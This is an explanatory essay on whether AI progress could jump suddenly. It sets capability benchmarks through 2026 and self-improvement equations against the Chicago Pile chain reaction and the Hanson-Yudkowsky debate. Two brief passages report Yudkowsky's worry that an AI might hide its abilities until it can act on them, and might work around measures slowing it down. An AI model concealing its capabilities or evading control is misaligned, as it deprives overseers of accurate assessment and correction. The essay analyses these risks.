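Language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. Researchers call the average error in these predictions the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the amount of computation used in training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When the researchers divided the computation C well between a larger model and longer training, the curve was approximately

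loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%, for both small and large models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion after the same amount of computation, because the smaller model had trained on much more text. This finding helped developers get a lower loss from the same computation, but the loss still fell gradually as computation increased.

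Companies still use the same kind of measure. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. A base model has been through only the prediction stage of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words among which the model is in effect guessing. The perplexity of a base model leaves out everything gained from later training, which has been the source of much recent progress.

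An AI's abilities can jump even when its loss falls smoothly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a minor paper about a slightly better test score. The same rate of progress later takes it from 66 to 200 in a single year, and it transforms society.

Something like this seemed to happen on individual tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

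In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness of new AI abilities came from how tests were scored. If a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all n symbols are right, the chance of a correct answer is about p^n. For a five-symbol answer, that chance is 3% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8 and 77% when p is 0.95. Steady improvement in p therefore looks like a sudden new skill. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the models' gains looked much more gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

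The choice of score accounts for many of the sudden gains, but probably not all of them. An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with a continuous score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer. Researchers still can't reliably predict when a given skill will appear.

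These sudden gains don't amount to a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. They came on different tasks at different model sizes, so average performance across tasks rose fairly smoothly. To match the nuclear case, a system would have to make sudden gains on many tasks at once, as Yudkowsky believes humans did.

### The record to late 2026

Looking for a break across many tasks requires a measure that combines them. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on its results in many tests. Globaia explains that the index estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of them. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models are meaningful.

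In September 2026 Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, 2 points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the discontinuity is

2 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.14 years, or about seven weeks

The bomb's jump, measured in the same way, was about 6,800 years. Even the seven weeks may be noise, because the 90% intervals in Epoch's table for the best models of mid-2026 extend about 3 points in each direction, more than the whole step.

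The largest steps in the table came earlier, with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| New record | Date | Points above the old record | Rate used, points a year | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 6 | 13 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 14 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 14 | 9 weeks |
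| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 14 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | 14 | 7 weeks |

The figure for o1-mini depends heavily on the earlier trend. Epoch's rate of 6 points a year is for models without reasoning, including some released after o1-mini. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate the step equals a little over two years of progress. If o1-mini's true score was at the bottom of its 90% interval, the step is less than half as large. All of these figures fall well short of the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts set for counting a jump.

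Reasoning models are still the closest thing to a secret sauce in this record. Their arrival brought a clear step up, and the record then rose more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning. This fits Grace's tentative observation that sharp changes in a trend's speed tend to coincide with jumps. But the early versions were only moderately better than their predecessors, and many improvements followed. The record rose by almost 20 points from o1 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in eleven steps of at most 3.2 points each.

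GPT-4 may have been a bigger break. It scored about 126 in March 2023, while a version of the older GPT-3.5 released three months later scored 113. The difference equals about eleven months of progress at the recent rate, but it can't be converted into years at the old rate because the table has almost nothing from before GPT-4. Later steps have been smaller and more frequent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and no later model has kept it for much more than three months.

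### Single tests that moved abruptly

Individual tests give a very different impression. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, but that setup used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The foundation considers 62.7% the fair figure for comparison with other models.

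AI models improved almost as quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of them, while Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company, had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. The two models are 12.5 points apart on Epoch's index, which is about eleven months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile reached about 75% on Tier 4, so the change looks more abrupt in one company's models than across the field.

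A percentage score can rise very fast while ability grows steadily. A test cannot distinguish between models that fail nearly every problem, or between models that solve nearly every problem, but between those extremes a moderate gain in ability can let a model solve most of the problems. One way to allow for this is to treat the score as a chance of success and convert it to odds. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 by early September, growing roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three results from different models are weak evidence of a trend, and the growth rate depends heavily on the exact starting score, but the leap in percentage terms may reflect steady, very rapid growth. Because the test was new, there was no earlier trend for the leap to break.

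Progress in computer security also seems unusually fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that models were completing cyber tasks beyond what the institute's earlier trend predicted. OpenAI calls Astra a "significant jump" in this field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for the previous model. Because 100% is the maximum, the test can't show whether Astra's ability extends further. On ExploitGym, another test of the same skill, Astra scored 42.4%.

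Some achievements have no intermediate scores. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic later cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A theorem is either proved or not, so a result like this arrives on a particular day even if the ability behind it has grown gradually, and a trend line through earlier test scores would not have given the date.

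### What a smooth index can miss

A combined score can stay level while its parts change a lot. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same overall score as Claude Fable 5.1 on its index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task and used about a third as many output tokens, the units of text a model generates. Astra's hallucination rate, which reflects how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. People choosing a model for medical or legal work might care more about that drop than about the overall score.

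The same averaging would obscure a sudden advance in one dangerous skill. If an index were a plain average of 40 tests and a model went from 0.5% to 62.7% on one of them, the average would rise by about a point and a half. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but it also reduces many abilities to one number. The atomic bomb brought a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar. An index of weapons that combined those measures with range, accuracy and reliability would have shown a smaller jump in 1945 than explosive power per kilogram alone, even though the bomb was just as destructive.

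Another difficulty is that nobody knows whether a point at 165 on Epoch's index represents the same gain in real ability as a point at 135. The index rises in a nearly straight line, but if later points represent larger gains, ability may have been accelerating. An index can also cover only the tests that exist and the models that its makers can test. Christiano expected the size of the steps to depend partly on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model. Yudkowsky worries that an AI could deliberately hide its abilities until it can act on them, in which case test scores would look smooth until then.

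Newer figures don't yet show a clear break. Artificial Analysis scored Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 in early September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 later that month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65. A twelve-point rise in under three months looks fast, but Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, and without a longer series on a single version there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare it with. Higher scores also don't always mean a more useful model. thezvi judged that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

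Even a perfect index would cover only a short period. If large jumps in AI came at random, once a decade on average, the chance of seeing none in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would be e^(−0.35), or about 70%. The smooth record is therefore fairly good evidence against jumps every year or two, but very weak evidence against one jump every ten or twenty years.

A longer record would help predict the next jump only if that jump came from the same process as the past data. More than eleven centuries of data on chemical explosives contained no hint of the atomic bomb in 1945, and another thousand years of data would not have helped. Reasoning models are a much smaller example of the same problem, since nothing in the slow rise of Epoch's record up to the summer of 2024 suggested they were coming.

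## The chain reaction as a model of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. The reactor's chain reaction went from dying out to growing when the average number of further fissions caused by each fission rose by about a tenth of one percent. He thinks AI might cross a similar threshold once it does most AI research. AI systems have only recently begun to do a substantial share of that research, so past test scores are weak evidence about what will happen at that stage.

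### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built Chicago Pile-1 in a rackets court under the stands of a university sports field. It contained 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Wooden rods covered with cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells the events of 2 December, when the 57th layer was in place and Fermi ordered the last rod out in small steps. After each step the counters clicked faster for a few minutes, then the neutron level settled at a higher value. At 3:25 p.m. the rod came out another twelve inches, and this time, as Fermi had predicted, the level did not settle. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings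 multiplied the level by about 16,000, although the multiplication factor k was only 1.0006.

The earlier levelling off follows from simple arithmetic. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, so new neutrons keep entering the pile. If one enters in every round, and each neutron leads to k neutrons in the next round, the number present approaches

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The sum is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Each pull on the rod raised k a little, so the neutron level settled higher each time. Once k reaches one, the sum has no limit and the level keeps climbing.

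The threshold looks even sharper when one ignores new arrivals and follows only the neutrons present at the start and their descendants. After 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons become fewer than one if k is 0.999 and about 22 million if k is 1.001. But this difference takes thousands of rounds to develop. After ten rounds, the two piles would have about 990 and 1,010 neutrons, a difference an observer could hardly detect.

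Fermi could control the pile because some neutrons are slow to appear. Most are prompt neutrons, released at the moment of fission, but about 0.6% are delayed until the fragments of the split nucleus decay. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the pile's k at 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of about every two minutes. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds at that k, with or without delayed neutrons, but the delayed neutrons stretched the average round from roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to a tenth of a second.

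A reactor's operators lose this protection when k exceeds one by about 0.65%. Beyond that point, which physicists call prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and the power rises too fast for operators to reinsert a control rod. The supplement describes this margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. Such an explosion would still be far from a nuclear detonation, for which Yudkowsky gives a k of around 2.3, which more than doubles the neutrons in each round.

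### From an exercise for the reader to a warning

In 2008 Yudkowsky used the pile in a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Their posts later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). At this stage Yudkowsky used the comparison only to argue that a process that repeats the same step may not behave smoothly, since a pile with a k of 0.9994 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.0006. He called the analogy to AI "inexact" and left it as an exercise for the reader.

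He also explained why the analogy was inexact. Every fission is much like the last, but an AI cannot repeatedly make the same improvement to the same line of code. It would have to find something new each time, so its progress would not follow a smooth, predictable curve. He thought one could still take a broad view and ask how many further improvements each improvement led to on average.

One reader of the post objected that the story contained nothing Hanson would dispute, and that Fermi had a precise model while Yudkowsky was offering general warnings about surprises. Another replied that Hanson's model was hardly precise either, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model that could produce numbers. The second reader thought the story only made a takeoff plausible, which seems a fair assessment of the 2008 version.

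Five years later, Yudkowsky added a footnote to the story saying that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used k as shorthand for the returns an AI gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and outlined what could happen for each range of k.

With k well below one, Yudkowsky imagined an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI's performance grows only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. An AI that starts with 1,000 units of work gains ln(1,000), or 6.908, units of performance. If it adds those units to its work, the gain becomes ln(1,006.908), or 6.915, and the next round changes almost nothing. With k slightly above one, AI would gradually join a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its gains, and growth would accelerate slowly enough that people would have some chance to react. He called this "combustion" and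 attributed the view roughly to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might eventually double in between a month and a year.

He reserved "explosion" for a prompt k much greater than one. An AI of this kind could reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on more computers. The distinction between prompt and delayed feedback is probably the most useful part of the comparison. The Chicago pile was critical only with the help of its delayed neutrons, so its reaction grew at the pace they set. AI progress could likewise feed on itself only with the help of new factories and better chips, and would then grow no faster than people could build the factories. A sudden takeoff requires software improvements and extra computer time to sustain the growth without new factories.

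Yudkowsky also noted that AI is harder to control than uranium because a capable AI might work around whatever was slowing it down. When a physicist inserts a cadmium rod, the bricks do not push it back out or rearrange themselves so that the rod absorbs fewer neutrons.

The 2025 supplement uses the pile as a warning, stressing that its useful range was narrow. Below that range the bricks did little, and just above it they would have caused a disaster. An imaginary sceptic in the text argues that stacking bricks must be safe because every such process eventually reaches a limit. The supplement replies that a bullet's speed also has a limit, yet the bullet still pierces skin. This refutes the sceptic's argument but doesn't show that AI has a similarly narrow range. The 0.65% margin comes from the share of neutrons that uranium releases late. The supplement gives no corresponding measurement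 for AI and says only that the threshold lies at some unknown point.

### Mediocre and great self-improvement

Christiano agreed that powerful AI would help people build better AI and that this could lead to runaway growth. But he argued in his 2018 essay that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it, so the world would already be changing quickly by the time runaway growth became possible.

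Yudkowsky answered in his 2021 commentary that simple feedback processes do not behave like this, because a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to vastly different outcomes. He did not deny that the mediocre system comes first. He remarked that a nearly critical pile had existed before the critical one in Chicago, but only an hour before. He suggested that the gap in AI might be something like a month, while Christiano was tacitly assuming years.

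Each of them can find some support in the pile. Its neutron level kept rising as k approached one, and a pile with a k of 0.999 multiplies its stray neutrons a thousandfold, so an observer would have seen large effects before the threshold, which fits Christiano's picture. But how long the observer would have had to react depended on how quickly Fermi ordered the rod out. The equivalent for AI is how quickly developers make systems more useful for research and put them to work on it. We can't infer that speed from the value of k at the threshold.

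Yudkowsky's figures also produce a large effect only over a great many rounds. If a round of AI development takes months, a few thousand rounds would take centuries. Over the ten or so rounds that might fit into a few years, a feedback factor slightly below one would give nearly the same result as one slightly above it. For AI to change dramatically in that time, the factor would have to be well above one, and the size of each gain would matter much more than the exact point at which the factor passed one.

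A better argument for suddenness is that the same increase in automation speeds up research much more when most of the work is already automated. Suppose AI could do half of the work in a research project instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would go twice as fast. With 90% automated it would go ten times as fast, and with 99% a hundred times. METR's late-2026 estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 would correspond to automating a little under half the work. This model is crude, since no experiment takes zero time, but it explains how years of moderate speed-ups could precede a much faster stage. It supports Christiano on the order of events and gives Yudkowsky some reason to expect the last part to go quickly.

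### Tools that improve tools

Hanson doubted that self-improvement was as new or as explosive as the pile suggested. He opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and sometimes a group of them improves unusually fast. He called these episodes "storms", and they usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

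The nearest real example Hanson could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had shown an audience of a thousand professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped the team much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights that usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

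In an exchange reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's results did not feed back quickly or deeply enough into the thing producing them. A better mouse did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI could change its own algorithms. Yudkowsky called this property "recursivity" and thought it largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. A commenter on a later post by Yudkowsky, *Recursion, Magic*, raised a similar doubt, asking why only changes to a mind's design should count as recursive when many innovations expand the range of things people can improve.

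In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky proposed a way to test how strong a loop is. Chip designers use computers, so better computers already help make better ones. He asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to work with machines from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had machines from 2018, then ten years in the future. If neither change made much difference, the loop would exist but be weak. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and could not answer.

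This question is more useful than asking whether a technology is "recursive", because its answer is a quantity. The answer also depends on what people do with the gains. Another comment on *Recursion, Magic* pointed out that neutrons in a pile have no choice about what they do next, while office workers who become 10% more productive need not spend the extra time making better computer tools. An AI company can likewise choose whether to use its computers to run AI researchers or to serve paying customers. Computing power used for customers doesn't contribute to further self-improvement, much as neutrons that escape the pile don't cause further fission there.

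Hanson's Engelbart example is stronger evidence against a small team racing ahead of everyone else than against rapid progress in AI as a whole. If better tools need thousands of small insights, a company that could run a million copies of a competent AI engineer might supply them without an outside community, whereas Engelbart could not copy his engineers. Still, the example shows that a self-improvement loop can fade out even when it is real and the people running it understand it well.

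### An equation for research that speeds itself up

Economists have a way to describe such loops that doesn't depend on uranium. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, traces the usual equation to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

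growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If it is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as people use up the easy ones. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve.

Now suppose AI systems do all of the research on a fixed number of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, is above one, and falls if r is below one. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

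Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β equal to 1, this factor is 0.87 when r is 1.2 and 1.15 when r is 0.8. The table covers ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 20 years |
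| 1 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

These differences are large, but nothing like the difference between 0.05 neutrons and 22 million. Software keeps improving on both sides of the threshold, but the pace slows below it and speeds up above it. The thousandfold gain takes about ten years near the threshold, and only about three weeks longer at r = 0.999 than at r = 1.001. Researchers could therefore cross the threshold without noticing, even though it is exact.

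An r of one also means something different from a k of one. When r is exactly one, software efficiency doubles at regular intervals, as the reaction in a pile does when k is constant and above one. The reaction in the Chicago pile doubled every two minutes. When r is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the equation, efficiency then becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 7.7 years at r = 1.2 in the example above and more than 1,400 years at r = 1.001. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, since some limit would intervene, but the doublings in a loop with r well above one could still get shorter, which never happens in a pile with a steady k.

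The speed of the acceleration depends on the values of λ and β, not just on their ratio r. With β at 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ to be 1.2 too, which would make a larger research force more productive per head. Economists normally assume the opposite. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

The resemblance to the pile returns when the supply of chips is growing. Suppose it grows at a rate n and r is below one. Software growth, g, becomes steady when the extra research effort just offsets the rising difficulty, or λ(n + g) = βg. Solving for g gives

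g = n × r ÷ (1 − r)

With chips growing at 20% a year, software would eventually grow at 20% a year when r is 0.5, 80% when r is 0.8 and 180% when r is 0.9. The formula divides by 1 − r, just as the pile's formula divides by 1 − k. A loop just below the threshold therefore greatly amplifies outside input, as the nearly critical pile amplified stray neutrons.

So very fast AI progress would not by itself prove that AI could keep accelerating unaided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has long had them. It reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. It also notes that some writers have treated full automation of AI research as sufficient for this. But in the equation above, AI already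 does all the research, and growth still slows if r is below one and the number of chips stays the same.

### Rounds that last for months

In the pile, k depended on the materials and their arrangement, so it stayed almost constant while the rod was still. The corresponding number for AI could change with every improvement, because each one uses up an idea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example of a loop that slows down. The first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the second, the second improves the third by a factor of only 1.5, and later generations achieve less and less. Efficiency has tripled after two rounds, and an observer might easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

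The other big difference is speed. A generation of AI can take months to train, while a generation of neutrons in the Chicago pile took about a tenth of a second on average. If developers doubled the efficiency of their software every three months, they would need three and a half years to match the 14 doublings that the pile went through in 28 minutes. Society would have to absorb an extraordinary change, but governments and companies would have time to see it happening.

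*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats "generation time", the time one round of self-improvement takes, as a central but neglected factor. It borrows the term from subjects that include the study of nuclear chain reactions. Differential equations like the economists' assume that every gain feeds back immediately, but in practice an AI has to finish an improvement before its successor can use it. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and ability can't become infinite in that period however large the gains are. Growth can still accelerate, and ability that doubled in one round, quadrupled in the next and grew sixteenfold in the one after would be explosive by any ordinary standard.

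The paper's example of a loop whose cycles do get shorter comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years and that AI researchers running on those computers design the next ones. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. This depends on every part of the process getting faster, including chip manufacturing. A factory that needs three months to make a chip would end this pattern within a few doublings.

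The feedback loops in AI research vary greatly in length. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that organises its work and gives it access to tools, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. This resembles Yudkowsky's contrast between prompt and delayed criticality. The paper argues that the fastest loops would soon stop producing improvements without progress in the slower ones, because a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI capable. On this view, AI might be able to keep improving itself without being prompt critical.

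It sketches a likely course in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each round, and settles at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Progress eventually levels off as the room for improvement shrinks. These limits don't make the process safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up in research would give society a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

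Computing power could stop the loop earlier. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an idea in AI often means training models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as combining two inputs, thinking and computation for experiments, and the dispute is over how well one can replace the other. If they are what economists call complements, more thinking is worth less and less without more experiments. For a simple illustration, let

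research effort = 2 ÷ (1/thinking + 1/computation)

and start with both inputs at 1. Doubling the thinking raises research effort by a third. Multiplying it by a thousand brings effort to just under 2, and no amount of further thinking can take it past 2. In a world like this, AI software would improve quickly for a while, after which the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would overwhelm the small remaining gains from additional AI researchers. If AI researchers could instead find good ideas with few experiments, the ceiling would be much higher or might not exist.

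Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that neither the length of training nor the computation needed for experiments necessarily prevents a runaway loop. Their online summary points out that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. If an experiment needs half the computation it used to, the same chips can run twice as many. This is a good reply to the claim that computing power sets an immediate limit, but it depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from experiments that use less computation. If only experiments on models as large as the newest ones reveal what will work there, the saving is smaller. Training time can also fall by a large factor and still have a minimum, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts.

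### What the estimates of r can support

Forethought's 2025 papers argue that the loop might well be strong enough to accelerate itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled efficiency in the areas of software for which estimates exist. That means r is above one, as a self-accelerating loop requires, but the paper puts the chance that such a loop would produce accelerating progress at only about even. Eth and Davidson likewise find that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both are claims about what might happen once AI can do the work of human researchers, not measurements of a loop already running by itself.

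The historical figures behind these judgements are also very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above one, but the range as a whole also extends below it. According to the post, the underlying measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

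Suppose the efficiency of some kind of software doubled four times while the research input doubled three times. Then r is 4/3, which is above the threshold of one. If the researchers measuring the input had missed one doubling, perhaps because companies don't publish how much their staff spend on experiments, r would be exactly one. An error that would hardly matter in most economic estimates would change the forecast from accelerating growth to steady growth.

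The estimates also come from a period when AI companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips at the same time, whereas an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would add a huge number of AI researchers to a roughly fixed stock of chips. If some of the past gains came from the additional chips, applying the same r to the additional researchers would overstate what they can achieve. Controlled experiments could help separate the two effects, for instance by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power. Such experiments would address a modern version of Yudkowsky's question about Intel's engineers.

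Even if r is above one today, it would also have to stay there long enough to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a lot of room for improvement, since by some measures language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, a few more than the Chicago pile's 14. But a distant limit isn't enough for the argument, because further improvements could become too difficult long before AI reaches it.

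METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is evidence that AI already helps with AI research, but it has little bearing on r. A company can work nearly twice as fast with today's AI whether or not the resulting improvements are enough to raise its speed again. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to know how the speed-up changes as the models improve, and how much of that change comes from additional chips and staff.

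Epoch's index has risen smoothly since late 2024, which is some evidence against a self-improvement loop having already been powerful, but equal steps on such an index are not necessarily equal gains in ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess ratings. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

The paper adds that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether an explosion will continue, because strong returns now could weaken later and weak returns could improve. If a 10% gain in ability raises the rate of progress by more than 10%, the paper still counts that as evidence for an explosion. It suggests that governments might also require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times were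 falling quickly and still had a long way to fall, a loop that now takes months could become much faster before it reached a limit.

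## What physicists foresaw, and what AI researchers can foresee

Leading physicists dismissed atomic energy a few years before the first reactor ran, and writers on AI often cite those dismissals as a warning against trusting calm experts. But once physicists understood fission, they predicted much of what a bomb would do before anyone had built one. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to worry.

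### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture in a London newspaper and was irritated. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates this to the day after the lecture, but notes that it may have been a few days later and that Szilard may not yet have been thinking of a reaction that grows exponentially.

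Rutherford repeated his dismissal until he died in 1937. He may not have fully believed it, since he privately warned a British minister that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. Ord mentions a suggestion that he was trying to discourage people from developing atomic weapons. Either way, his public statements were a poor guide to what was coming.

Szilard's foresight also looks less impressive on closer inspection. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard's 1934 patent application assumed a kind of nuclear reaction nobody had observed, in which one neutron would release more than one and so start a chain reaction. Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity, not the splitting of a nucleus, and planned to start his search with elements far from uranium. Some of his schemes relied on particles that turned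 out to be unstable. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. If Wellerstein is right, the physicists who ignored Szilard were being reasonable, even though Rutherford was wrong about atomic power.

Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium nuclei in 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Chemists in Berlin identified fission in December 1938. Ord knows of only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea within about a week.

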